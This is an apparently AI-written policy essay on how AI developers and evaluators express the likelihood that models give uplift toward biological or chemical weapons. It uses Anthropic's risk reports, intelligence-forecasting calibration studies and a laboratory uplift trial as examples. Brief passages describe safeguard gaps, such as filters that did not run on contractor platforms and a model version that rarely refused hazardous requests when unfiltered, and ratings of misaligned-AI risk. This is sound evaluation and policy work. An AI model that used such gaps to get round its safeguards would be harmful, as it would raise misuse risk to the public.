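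A government would probably want the third row, which Anthropic's ratings don't cover. An official who reads that "absolute" risk is very low might conclude that AI as a whole adds very little risk, but the rating describes a hypothetical industry in which everyone is as careful as Anthropic.

Anthropic has a sensible reason for separating the risk it adds from the risk the industry creates, since it can't control what other companies do. It argues in its policy that if one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, the world could become less safe. But the two risks are hard to separate fully, because Anthropic also influences the industry. It acknowledges that its work may help competitors build powerful models sooner, possibly without matching safeguards, and calls this a meaningful caveat to its low ratings.

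### The August revision

Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, rated the risk from known weapons "low". It also changed the February rating from "very low" to "low", after Anthropic discovered that its safeguards had not been working as described.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block dangerous biology did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors had weak screening. In February, Anthropic had listed the users it exempted from the filters: up to 10,000 at one life-sciences company, US government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others. It had not considered the feedback platforms.

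Anthropic later used an AI model to search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but it now thought it more likely that other gaps existed.

Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but readers can learn little about the reason for it from the word "low". Anthropic's knowledge of its safeguards had changed. The models in use in February had not become more capable, and nobody had found an attack. A reader who saw only that the rating had risen could reasonably think AI was now helping novices more. Separate ratings for uplift without safeguards and for the strength of the safeguards would have shown which had changed.

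Anthropic also used the scale to express confidence. It raised its rating for the risk from misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It made the change because it was less certain, though it thought its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. Intelligence agencies try to prevent this confusion by stating likelihood and confidence separately.

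Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic again acknowledged "substantial uncertainty" in its section on weapons, but this time published some estimates for novel weapons. It put the chance that a given threat actor would attempt one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1–10%, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade.

Multiplying these figures gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Anthropic's overall range was from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which fits if there are about ten actors. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, but with numbers a critic can still say exactly where they disagree. Mowshowitz thinks the estimated chance of use is far too low, given the history of accidental releases. He also notes that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps. The estimate describes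 the threat but not the uplift, which would require a second set of figures for a world without the model.

Even with these numbers, Mowshowitz doubts that a strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium". He would call the overall risk from misaligned AI "medium", while Anthropic calls it "low", and readers can't tell how much of that disagreement is about the facts rather than what the labels mean.

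### "We cannot rule out"

Anthropic introduced its stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would give uplift to people with basic scientific training. It called the decision precautionary. "No longer confidently rule out" doesn't specify a probability, since an assessor might be unable to rule out something with a 1% chance or a 60% chance.

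The planning trial in the February report shows how such a judgment can arise. People with only the internet scored 25%, so Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times that score was 70%. People using Opus 4 scored 63%, with a margin of 13 points either way. The best estimate was below the threshold, but the range extended above it, to 76%. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, the top of the range was 53%, and Anthropic was comfortable ruling out the need for the stronger safeguards. It based both decisions on several tests, including this one.

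"Cannot rule out" is a poor way to describe a claim that the evidence favours. On a set of data-analysis tasks in biology, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73% and human experts scored 62%. Anthropic reported that it was "unable to rule out" that the model performed at or above the experts' level, although the scores are evidence that it did.

The phrase can also become true because the tests are weak. Anthropic reserves its expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, where the choice of safeguards is in doubt, and gives its most capable models the stronger safeguards without a new trial. This is a reasonable way to spend money on safety, but it means that the planning-trial result listed for Opus 4.6 came from Opus 4, and that the evidence about uplift gets older as the models improve.

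Whether a developer should add safeguards depends on how much harm they would prevent and how much they cost, as well as on how likely the model is to be dangerous. Suppose that, if the model is dangerous, safeguards would prevent harm 1,000 times as large as their cost. They are then worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.1%. Someone who learns only that the developer added safeguards can tell that it thought the chance was above some threshold, but not what the threshold was.

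A developer loosening its safeguards also doesn't mean that the model has become less dangerous. Anthropic launched Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. In August, it cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. It did so because it had improved the filter's ability to distinguish harmless questions from harmful ones, not because the model had become less dangerous.

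Over sixteen months, Anthropic's wording about help with known weapons moved from precaution towards fact.

| Date | Models | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could "no longer confidently rule out" uplift |
| February 2026 | Models with the stronger safeguards | "Potentially do meet" the threshold |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | "We treat the model as having" CB-1 capabilities |
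| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | "We judge that the model has" CB-1 capabilities |

A company can treat a model as dangerous while thinking it probably isn't, but it can't honestly judge the model to be dangerous while thinking that. The last change of verb therefore looks like a substantial change of belief, though it might only be a change of wording, and we can't tell which from the summary. All four statements lead to much the same safeguards, so a developer has little practical reason to distinguish them. Governments and other developers do, because they may need to decide what to do about a similar model that has no safeguards.

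An evaluator can avoid the problem by using two sentences, such as "We think there is about a 20% chance that the model could enable a novice to complete this task. We have added the stronger safeguards because the harm would be catastrophic if it could." The first sentence can turn out to be wrong, and people can accept it but still disagree with the second.

Other developers have used similar language. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an earlier comparison of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, all four said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. This judgment triggered safeguards, as "cannot rule out" did at Anthropic. The companies differed greatly in how much they disclosed about those safeguards.

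### Outside reviews

A reviewer can say that the evidence doesn't justify a rating without saying that the rating is wrong. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk from automated research was "very low". METR, which had access to some non-public material, concluded that Anthropic's report did not "adequately support its conclusion". The true risk could still be very low, but the criticism affects how confident readers can be in that rating. The review concerned AI doing research by itself, not weapons, but the same distinction applies to any rating.

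A group of outside reviewers examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and agreed that the model was "unlikely" to cross CB-2. Anthropic had said that the model "falls short" of the threshold, with no likelihood term, so the reviewers' wording was weaker than the judgment they were endorsing. The reviewers gave no scale for "unlikely". On the PHIA yardstick, it would mean a 25–35% chance that the model had crossed the threshold, which is not reassuring for a weapon that could rival COVID-19.

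An official who quoted only the same reviewers' "unlikely" would omit their concerns about the evidence. The reviewers complained that the judgment depended too much on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons. They also estimated that people attempting one of the automated tests had two to ten times the model's resources. If so, the model's score may understate its ability. They were also troubled that Anthropic had not reported any outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities.

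SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and found "mixed changes" compared with earlier models rather than "a distinct step change". The statement and its baseline are clear, but the baseline is the previous generation, which already outscored experts. The finding means that the model is about as capable as its predecessors, not that it is harmless.

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra also showed why a judgment has to name the version of the model, because some versions helped with a hazardous task that others refused. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early version refused only about 2% of requests on that task, where earlier models had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards refused every request throughout.

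OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for novel threats using a model version without safeguards. According to Turner, they reported that it "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". The words "in our tests" limit this judgment, because the experts used minimal prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge. Their verdict is evidence about novices looking for ideas and doesn't cover an expert who already has one.

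### Why developers use words

Anthropic says it is hard to translate test results into real-world risk because it doesn't know enough about the skills of potential attackers, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and it can test only harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks. For novel weapons, it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most.

The mix of evidence makes these judgments harder to word. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Their scores are exact and easy to compare between models, but they don't measure how often any kind of attacker would succeed.

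Developers also want room for judgment. In its policy, Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe instead of a fixed test score, because it can't yet say in detail which tests will matter. It admits that, with this approach, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

These are good reasons for wide ranges, but numbers were sometimes available. In February, Anthropic wrote that AI "could materially increase the likelihood" of chemical and biological attacks, and cited *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. That study estimates that if AI increased the share of science graduates able to make a dangerous pathogen by 10 percentage points and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That is an increase of 0.85 percentage points, to nearly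 seven times the original chance. The estimate depends on those conditions and partly on expert opinion, but readers can't learn either its size or its conditions from the word "materially".

The need for secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold some results. OpenAI declined to publish the details of its experts' search for novel threats because the findings could draw attention to harmful ideas, and Anthropic has redacted parts of its reports for public safety. But a company could state the range of probabilities it means by "very low" without revealing anything about a weapon or a safeguard.

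## Should evaluators give numbers as well as words?

Evaluators should usually put a number beside each likelihood term. Readers can check numbers against later events and see differences that a single word hides. Adding a number doesn't make a judgment accurate, though, and the few forecasts of AI uplift that anyone has been able to check were inaccurate by a wide margin.

### How to check calibration

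To check a forecaster's calibration, we group their past judgments by stated probability and compare each probability with the share of events in that group that happened. Small groups are a poor test. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten events a 70% chance each, there is about a 92% chance that five to nine of them will happen, so a result of 50% or 90% would not be evidence of poor calibration.

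The Brier score sums up a forecaster's accuracy in one figure, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Let f be the forecast probability, let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and let N be the number of forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²

A perfect score is 0, and lower scores are better. Here are five invented forecasts for the coming year.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
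|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals start selling a new AI tool for writing scam messages | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| A developer tightens a model's safeguards after release | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| An uplift trial finds a statistically significant gain for novices | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| A free model matches the best paid one on a biology test | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| A developer withdraws a model because of misuse | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

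The squared gaps add up to 0.64, so the Brier score is 0.128. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. But if a developer had withdrawn a model, the last squared gap would have been 0.81 and the score 0.288, which is worse than 0.25. With only five forecasts, one unexpected outcome can make a good forecaster score badly.

Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If 40% of events in a set happen, a forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone which events to expect. The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

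### The record of intelligence forecasts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The Brier score was 0.074, and 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The researchers split the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

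Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the overall frequency of such events as the probability. The analysts did much better than this, mainly through discrimination. Their calibration error came mostly from underconfidence, since events they called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often.

Mandel and Barnes showed that an agency could correct for this by making its forecasts more extreme. Their adjustment, which changed 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%, for example, cut the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. But it also changed 10% to zero, which would be reckless in a forecast about a catastrophic attack. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies not to copy the adjustment without first studying their own forecasts.

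The Canadian analysts recorded their numbers in internal versions of their reports but left them out of the finished ones. An AI developer that won't publish probabilities could do the same, and would at least learn how accurate its judgments are. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers still weren't testable because their outcomes were ambiguous, usually because the analyst had described the event too loosely.

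Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, caution that the Canadian questions may have been easy. Nearly all the forecasts covered less than a year, and over half earned an almost perfect score. Weather is easier to predict in Phoenix than in St. Louis, so a better Brier score doesn't always mean a better forecaster. A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, converted the likelihood terms in 2,013 forecasts into numbers. It again found very good calibration with some underconfidence, and it found no support for easy topics being the main reason for the good calibration.

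Other security officials have done much worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Nearly all the officials (96%) would have scored better if they had been less certain in every judgment. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence.

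The contrast may have more to do with working conditions than with nationality. The officials were answering quick survey questions, whereas the Canadian analysts consulted colleagues and had to defend their forecasts to managers. AI evaluators may work under conditions somewhere in between because, according to METR, companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Evaluators can't assume they share either group's bias, and would have to score their own judgments to find out. Most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021).

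### What rounding costs

Replacing a number with an official term such as "likely" loses information only if forecasters can reliably tell 60% from 70%. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether they can, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 questions in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the band it fell into, then calculated how much the Brier scores rose (higher is worse). The table gives the average increase for all forecasters and for "superforecasters", the top 2% of performers each year.

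| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven ICD 203 bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three bands, like low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two bands, like "we assess" or its absence | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The official American bands reduced most forecasters' accuracy very little. A 0.7% increase would raise the group's average score from 0.153 to about 0.154. The percentages for superforecasters are larger partly because their scores were already so low. These results are weak evidence for replacing the ICD 203 terms with numbers, but good evidence against scales with only two or three steps. A developer that rates risks only as "very low", "low" or "medium" may be losing much of what its best evaluators know.

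The study probably understates how much is lost by using words, because it assumes that every reader takes a term to mean the middle of its band, when real readers' interpretations vary widely. Friedman and colleagues recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30% but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". He thought the odds were favourable.

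### The 1976 trial

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried publishing percentages in January 1976, after senior Pentagon officials complained about vague language. Its director later recalled the thinking that "if the weatherman could use numbers", analysts could be more precise too. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how analysts gave each judgment a percentage for its probability and a letter, A, B or C, for their confidence in the source material.

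The agency then asked 750 readers what they thought, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. In July it dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all major judgments in one of its main series of reports. It kept using percentages until at least August 1977, and probably for about two years longer.

The survey is weak evidence that numbers helped. Only 17% of the readers replied, and people who cared about the experiment were probably more likely to reply. Respondents also said that percentages made them more confident in the agency's judgments, which would be a benefit only if that confidence was justified. Nobody could tell if it was, since the agency didn't consistently track whether its judgments came true.

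Marchio found no definitive explanation for the end of the trial, but he thinks the departure of its most senior supporters in 1977 was among the main causes. Interviews that year with 97 producers and readers of intelligence showed little demand for explicit probability scales. Some analysts had too little training, and others feared that percentages would make a hunch look like a measurement. None of this shows that the percentages were less accurate than words, but by 2015 the DIA had forbidden analysts to use percentages for likelihood in its reports.

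### False precision, caution and blame

Britain's PHIA still holds that numbers can make a judgment look more precise than it is. The concern is reasonable, because an evaluator who writes "37%" may have no better evidence than one who writes "unlikely". But readers can't tell from a vague word how weak the evidence is, and they may think the evaluator had an exact figure in mind and left it out.

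*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2023) argues for giving the best estimate and saying separately how much it might change. An evaluator could write, "Our estimate is 14%, but another month of testing could easily move it to 5% or 30%." Rounding causes errors when readers combine estimates. If an attack has three independent steps, each with a 14% chance of success, the whole attack has a 0.27% chance. Rounding each figure to 10% would give 0.1%, just over a third as much.

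Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, found that numbers made decision-makers more cautious, although critics also worry that precise numbers would make them bolder. They described military operations to security officials and members of the public, giving the chances in either words or numbers. In one group of 199 officials, average support for a hostage rescue was 5.33 out of 7 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting to gather more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. In another group of 208 officials, overall support for action also fell with numbers, but the fall was not statistically significant.

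The numbers may have made people cautious simply by correcting a misreading. The researchers translated "likely" as 65%, but readers in Wintle and colleagues' experiment took it to mean about 73% on average. It's also unclear what caution would mean for AI, since an official who hesitates to act on an uplift judgment might delay either a model's release or restrictions on it. The greater willingness to seek information is easier to apply, because in either case the official might ask for a better test.

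Numbers may have a different effect on the people who write judgments. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked officials and members of the public to estimate probabilities, and found that those who used numbers were more overconfident than those who used words. The effect was strongest among the least accurate participants. But the larger study of NATO officials found no meaningful difference between words and numbers. Evaluators new to percentages should probably have some training before they use them, but the evidence doesn't justify limiting them to words.

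Giving numbers can also expose analysts to more blame. An analyst who wrote "10%" may look foolish if the event happens, while one who used vague wording can reinterpret the judgment afterwards. Tetlock and Mellers point out that people usually blame forecasters more for missing a disaster than for a false alarm. An analyst whose only mistake was failing to predict a world war would get little credit for the rest of their record. The Brier score, however, treats misses and false alarms equally.

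An agency can reduce the problem by judging analysts on many forecasts together, since one in ten events given a 10% chance should happen. If it punishes each miss separately, analysts can most easily respond by raising more alarms, which doesn't make them any better at telling real threats from false ones. Using words instead of numbers offers little protection from blame when the words have official ranges, since an analyst who wrote "highly unlikely" on the PHIA yardstick has already committed to a chance of about 10–20%.

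### The low end of the scale

On the PHIA yardstick, "remote chance" covers both a probability of 1 in 25 and a probability of 1 in a million. If a successful attack would kill 100,000 people, the expected toll is 4,000 deaths a year at a yearly chance of 1 in 25, and 0.1 at 1 in a million. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent 2,000 expected deaths a year in the first case and one every twenty years in the second. A government might spend billions on that safeguard at the higher probability and nothing at the lower one.

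The phrase "we cannot rule out" is also imprecise. A US explanatory note that Marchio reproduces reserves it for unlikely events whose consequences are serious enough to mention.

Evaluators could describe a low probability in several other ways. The table shows how each would express an estimate of 0.2%.

| Method | Wording | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current PHIA term | "Remote chance" | Familiar to officials | Also covers 4% and 0.0001% |
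| Finer band with its own term | "Very remote chance (0.1–1%)" | Fits the existing scale | Readers must learn a new term |
| Odds | "499 to 1 against" | Familiar to people who bet | Awkward to combine with other estimates |
| Single frequency | "About 1 in 500" | Easy to compare with other risks | Can look more exact than it is |
| Order of magnitude | "Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100" | Makes clear that the estimate is rough | Hides changes of up to tenfold |

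American analysts have tried some of these. At least four national estimates between 1992 and 1994 used bettor's odds or percentages. A 1983 estimate of the Soviet space programme gave numerical ranges for five terms, but the lowest range was "less than 10 percent", so it had the same problem as the PHIA yardstick.

A range of about one order of magnitude seems the best default for most evaluators, with a central estimate if they have one. In the forecasting tournament, superforecasters lost a lot of accuracy when Friedman and colleagues rounded their forecasts between 0% and 14% to the middle of that band. For forecasters as a whole, the same rounding made the average score slightly worse and the median score slightly better. People without a strong record may therefore add little accuracy by choosing between 2% and 5%. We can't learn from the tournament whether anyone can distinguish a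 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance.

Testing such estimates against experience takes a very long time. If one evaluator puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack at 4% and another at 1 in a million, it would take about 74 years without an attack for the evidence to favour the second estimate by 20 to 1. Favouring 0.03% over 0.3% by the same margin would take about 1,100 years without an attack, even if the risk stayed constant. Evaluators can test themselves on more common events, such as the results of uplift trials, but a good record there is only indirect evidence that they can judge very rare ones.

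### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

Before the results of the Active Site laboratory trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares the predictions with the share of novices who completed all three core tasks.

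| | Internet only | With AI | Implied absolute uplift | Implied relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

Which group looks most accurate depends on the measure. Superforecasters came closest on the two success rates and on absolute uplift. Virologists greatly overestimated what novices could do, but their medians imply the relative uplift closest to the result. The uplift figures compare group medians, so they may differ from what a typical member of each group expected.

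Chance could explain part of the error. If the true success rate without AI had been 12%, five or fewer people in a group of 76 would have succeeded about 9% of the time. But if the true rate with AI had been 27%, four or fewer people in a group of 77 would have succeeded only about once in a million trials, so the median forecast for the AI group was clearly too high. The trial is weaker evidence about the ratio between the groups' success rates, because so few people succeeded.

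The differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant either. Parry and colleagues scored people on 12 questions about the same trial, so anyone who overestimated novices in general would tend to get many of them wrong. The results don't establish that superforecasters are better than virologists at predicting uplift.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

FRI also asked the forecasters how likely people were to cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. It defined a major outbreak as one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

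After learning the trial's result, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues write in their summary that "most forecasters" revised their estimates down slightly. But by their own count, only 26 of the 65 (40%) lowered their estimates, while 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Readers can discover this because the post includes the numbers.

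When FRI asked forecasters to imagine a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory thus only roughly doubled their estimate, presumably because an outbreak also depends on motives, materials and many other things that a trial doesn't test.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the institute's earlier study, a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants thought AI wouldn't do so until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

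The experts also considered a future in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. They put the yearly risk at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. On the PHIA yardstick, both figures are a "remote chance", so an official who saw only the words might conclude that the measures made no difference.

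The numbers also show a possible inconsistency. The condition under which the experts put the risk at 1.5% had already been met when FRI surveyed the forecasters for the Active Site trial, yet the forecasters' median was still 0.3%. The two panels and the definitions of an outbreak weren't identical, so this doesn't prove anyone contradicted themselves. Some forecasters may not have known about the test result, and others may have decided the test was a poor guide to real attacks, as the trial later suggested.

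Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. These errors don't support a general rule that experts overestimate or underestimate uplift.

The forecasts of an epidemic will remain almost untested even after 2028. If none occurs, that will favour a 0.3% estimate over a 1.5% estimate by only about 1.01 to 1. If one occurs, it will favour the higher estimate by 5 to 1, though investigators might take years to agree on whether people caused it.

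New uplift trials would provide a quicker test. After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7% of novices to complete the core tasks with AI in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The middle half of forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%, but the forecasters had seen each other's earlier answers, and their agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the older models' serious mistakes, so 7% may be too low.

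Active Site intends to repeat its trial, and METR suggests running such trials about twice a year. At that pace, collecting twenty results would take ten years. Evaluators could build a record sooner by also forecasting the result of each task, the next model's scores and the number of errors in participants' plans. They would have to write down each probability before they knew the result, and avoid counting forecasts about the same trial as independent successes or failures.

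## How should an evaluator write the judgment for each actor?

An evaluator should write a separate judgment for each actor type and decide what each judgment is about before seeing any results. The procedure has eight steps.

1. Define the actor by skill, money, time and access, including access to models without safeguards.
2. Fix the outcome, the baseline and the time horizon, and name the smallest uplift that would matter.
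3. Report the measured effect as both absolute and relative uplift, with raw counts and intervals.
4. List the differences between the test and a real attack, and how each could distort the result.
5. Judge the probability that the uplift exceeds the size named in step 2.
6. Write that probability as a number, followed by the likelihood term and its range.
7. State confidence, and the reasons for it, in a separate sentence.
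8. Name the main assumptions, what would change the judgment, and what has changed since the last one.

For a forecast, steps 5 and 6 produce a sentence like this:

> There is about a *number*% chance (*likelihood term and range*) that, over *period*, *model and version* will raise the success rate of *actor* at *outcome* by at least *size*, compared with *baseline*.

Steps 1 and 2 and most of step 4 don't depend on the test results, so a developer can write them months before testing and reuse them for the next model. This helps when the developer has only days or weeks to test a model before release. If there is no time for a new trial, the evaluator can use an older one and lower the confidence rating.

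Another objection is that developers grade themselves. They can at least make it hard to change the threshold afterwards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires a developer to state which scores would indicate a dangerous capability, and whether it chose them before or after running the test. In one of the standard's invented examples, a developer tells British and American government institutes in advance about five warning signs, any three of which would raise the model's risk rating. One is a novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points, a threshold that people could dispute but would find hard to misread. An outside reviewer could also write down a probability before seeing the developer's, and the report could print both.

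### The Active Site figures

The Active Site laboratory trial is a good test of the procedure because its results are easy to misstate. The actor is a novice with a four-hour lesson in using AI, up to 156 hours of laboratory time, and access to AI models without their usual filters. The description doesn't include a budget because the laboratory was already stocked. An evaluator therefore couldn't use the trial to judge how far about $15,000 would go for the small group in another *STREAM (ChemBio)* example.

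The outcome is success at harmless laboratory tasks, and the baseline is using the internet without AI. The period was the summer of 2025, so the judgment should be in the past tense.

For the three core tasks combined, Hong and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval for absolute uplift of −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points. This excludes a gain of ten points, but the interval for relative uplift (0.24 to 2.62) includes a doubling. An evaluator would make the trial look quite conclusive by reporting only the absolute interval, or almost uninformative by reporting only the relative one.

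The absolute uplift was 13.6 points on cell culture, with an interval from −1.8 to 28.1, and ranged from −2.8 to 6.3 points on the other four tasks. An evaluator who reported only cell culture would be choosing the most alarming of the five results.

### Five likelihood terms from one result

The researchers' pooled estimate for a typical task was 1.42, with an 85.5% probability of some benefit, which is "highly likely" on the PHIA yardstick.

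An evaluator can also use the upper end of the estimate's 95% credible interval (0.74 to 2.62). If the 5% of probability outside the interval is split evenly between the two ends, there is a 2.5% chance that the true ratio is above 2.62, which is a "remote chance". Hong and colleagues don't say how the 5% is split, but the term is right either way because at most 5% can be above the interval. The confidence interval for the core tasks happens to have the same upper end, but it doesn't give a probability that the true ratio lies inside it, so an evaluator should be careful to cite the credible interval.

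We can estimate the probabilities in between by assuming that the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve fitted to the two ends of the credible interval. This curve gives an 85% chance of any benefit, close to the researchers' own figure, so the approximation is reasonable.

| Relative uplift on a typical task | Probability | PHIA term |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 (any benefit) | 85.5% | Highly likely |
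| More than 1.25 | about 63% | Likely |
| More than 1.5 | about 41% | Realistic possibility |
| More than 2 | about 13% | Highly unlikely |
| More than 2.62 | about 2.5% | Remote chance |

All five terms are correct, so the evaluator has to state the size of the benefit in step 2. If no one did, the report should include at least two rows, one for any benefit and one for a large benefit.

These probabilities apply only to the models, people and tasks in the trial, or to others very like them. A "typical" task means a hypothetical sixth task from the same family as the five in the trial. Five tasks are a small sample for estimating how much tasks vary, and the family doesn't include buying materials without attracting attention. The novices were mostly undergraduates who had volunteered for paid work. The AI group used models from 2025, which made mistakes that newer ones avoid.

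### From the test to an attack

The U.S. AI Safety Institute sorts tests by how closely they resemble misuse. A test can be a close match for the harmful task, a safe substitute for it, one part of it, a different task that needs similar abilities, or an easier task. An evaluator should say which of these applies. The Active Site tasks were safe substitutes for parts of a longer procedure, so they differ from an attack in several ways.

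| In the trial | In a real attack | Probable effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Models from mid-2025 | Newer models | Uplift too low |
| No filters | Filters, unless the attacker gets round them | Uplift too high for ordinary users |
| Stocked laboratory | Attacker must find equipment and materials | Success rates too high, effect on uplift unknown |
| Separate tasks, some of them simplified | One connected procedure | Success rates too high, effect on uplift unknown |
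| Eight weeks, with no outside help | Possibly longer, and with help | Success rates too low, effect on uplift unknown |
| Paid volunteers | People who want to cause harm | Unknown |

In half the rows, we can guess how the difference affects success but not how it affects uplift. A stocked laboratory, for example, helps people with and without AI. Whether it helps one group more depends on how useful AI is for finding equipment, which the trial didn't measure. So an evaluator can't correct the estimate of 1.42 by adding up the rows. The table still shows critics which assumption to challenge, and it may suggest what to test next.

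### A flawed judgment and a corrected one

Someone in a hurry might summarise the trial like this:

> AI is highly likely to give malicious actors a 1.4-fold uplift in developing biological weapons. We have high confidence in this because it comes from a randomised trial. We found no uplift for states.

The first sentence misapplies the 85.5%, which is the chance of any benefit. The chance of a benefit of at least 1.4-fold is only about even. The sentence also calls novices "malicious actors" and describes harmless tasks as weapons development, and it omits the baseline and the date. The second sentence infers too much from randomisation, which makes the trial's two groups comparable but doesn't make the trial resemble an attack. The last sentence reports a finding about people nobody tested.

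Here is a corrected version:

> In a 2025 trial, people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting harmless biology tasks in a stocked laboratory. There is about an 85% chance (highly likely, 80–90%) that unfiltered AI models raised such people's success rate at a typical task of this kind, compared with the internet alone. There is about a 2.5% chance (remote chance, up to 5%) that the models multiplied it by more than 2.6. The best estimate is a ratio of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74–2.62), which would mean about 4 more successes on a task that 10 in 100 novices could already do. On the three core tasks together, 4 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 5 of 76 without it, a difference of −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9) and a ratio of 0.79 (0.24–2.62). We have moderate confidence in these judgments. The researchers assigned people at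 random, and the staff who marked the results did not know who had used AI, but few people finished the core tasks and the researchers chose the pooled analysis afterwards. We make no judgment here about how much current models would help a novice carry out an attack. The trial's estimate is probably too low for newer models, but we don't know by how much. We assume that the five tasks are a fair sample of the laboratory skills involved. A repeat of the trial with current models could change our view in either direction. This judgment differs from our previous one mainly because that one relied on written tests.

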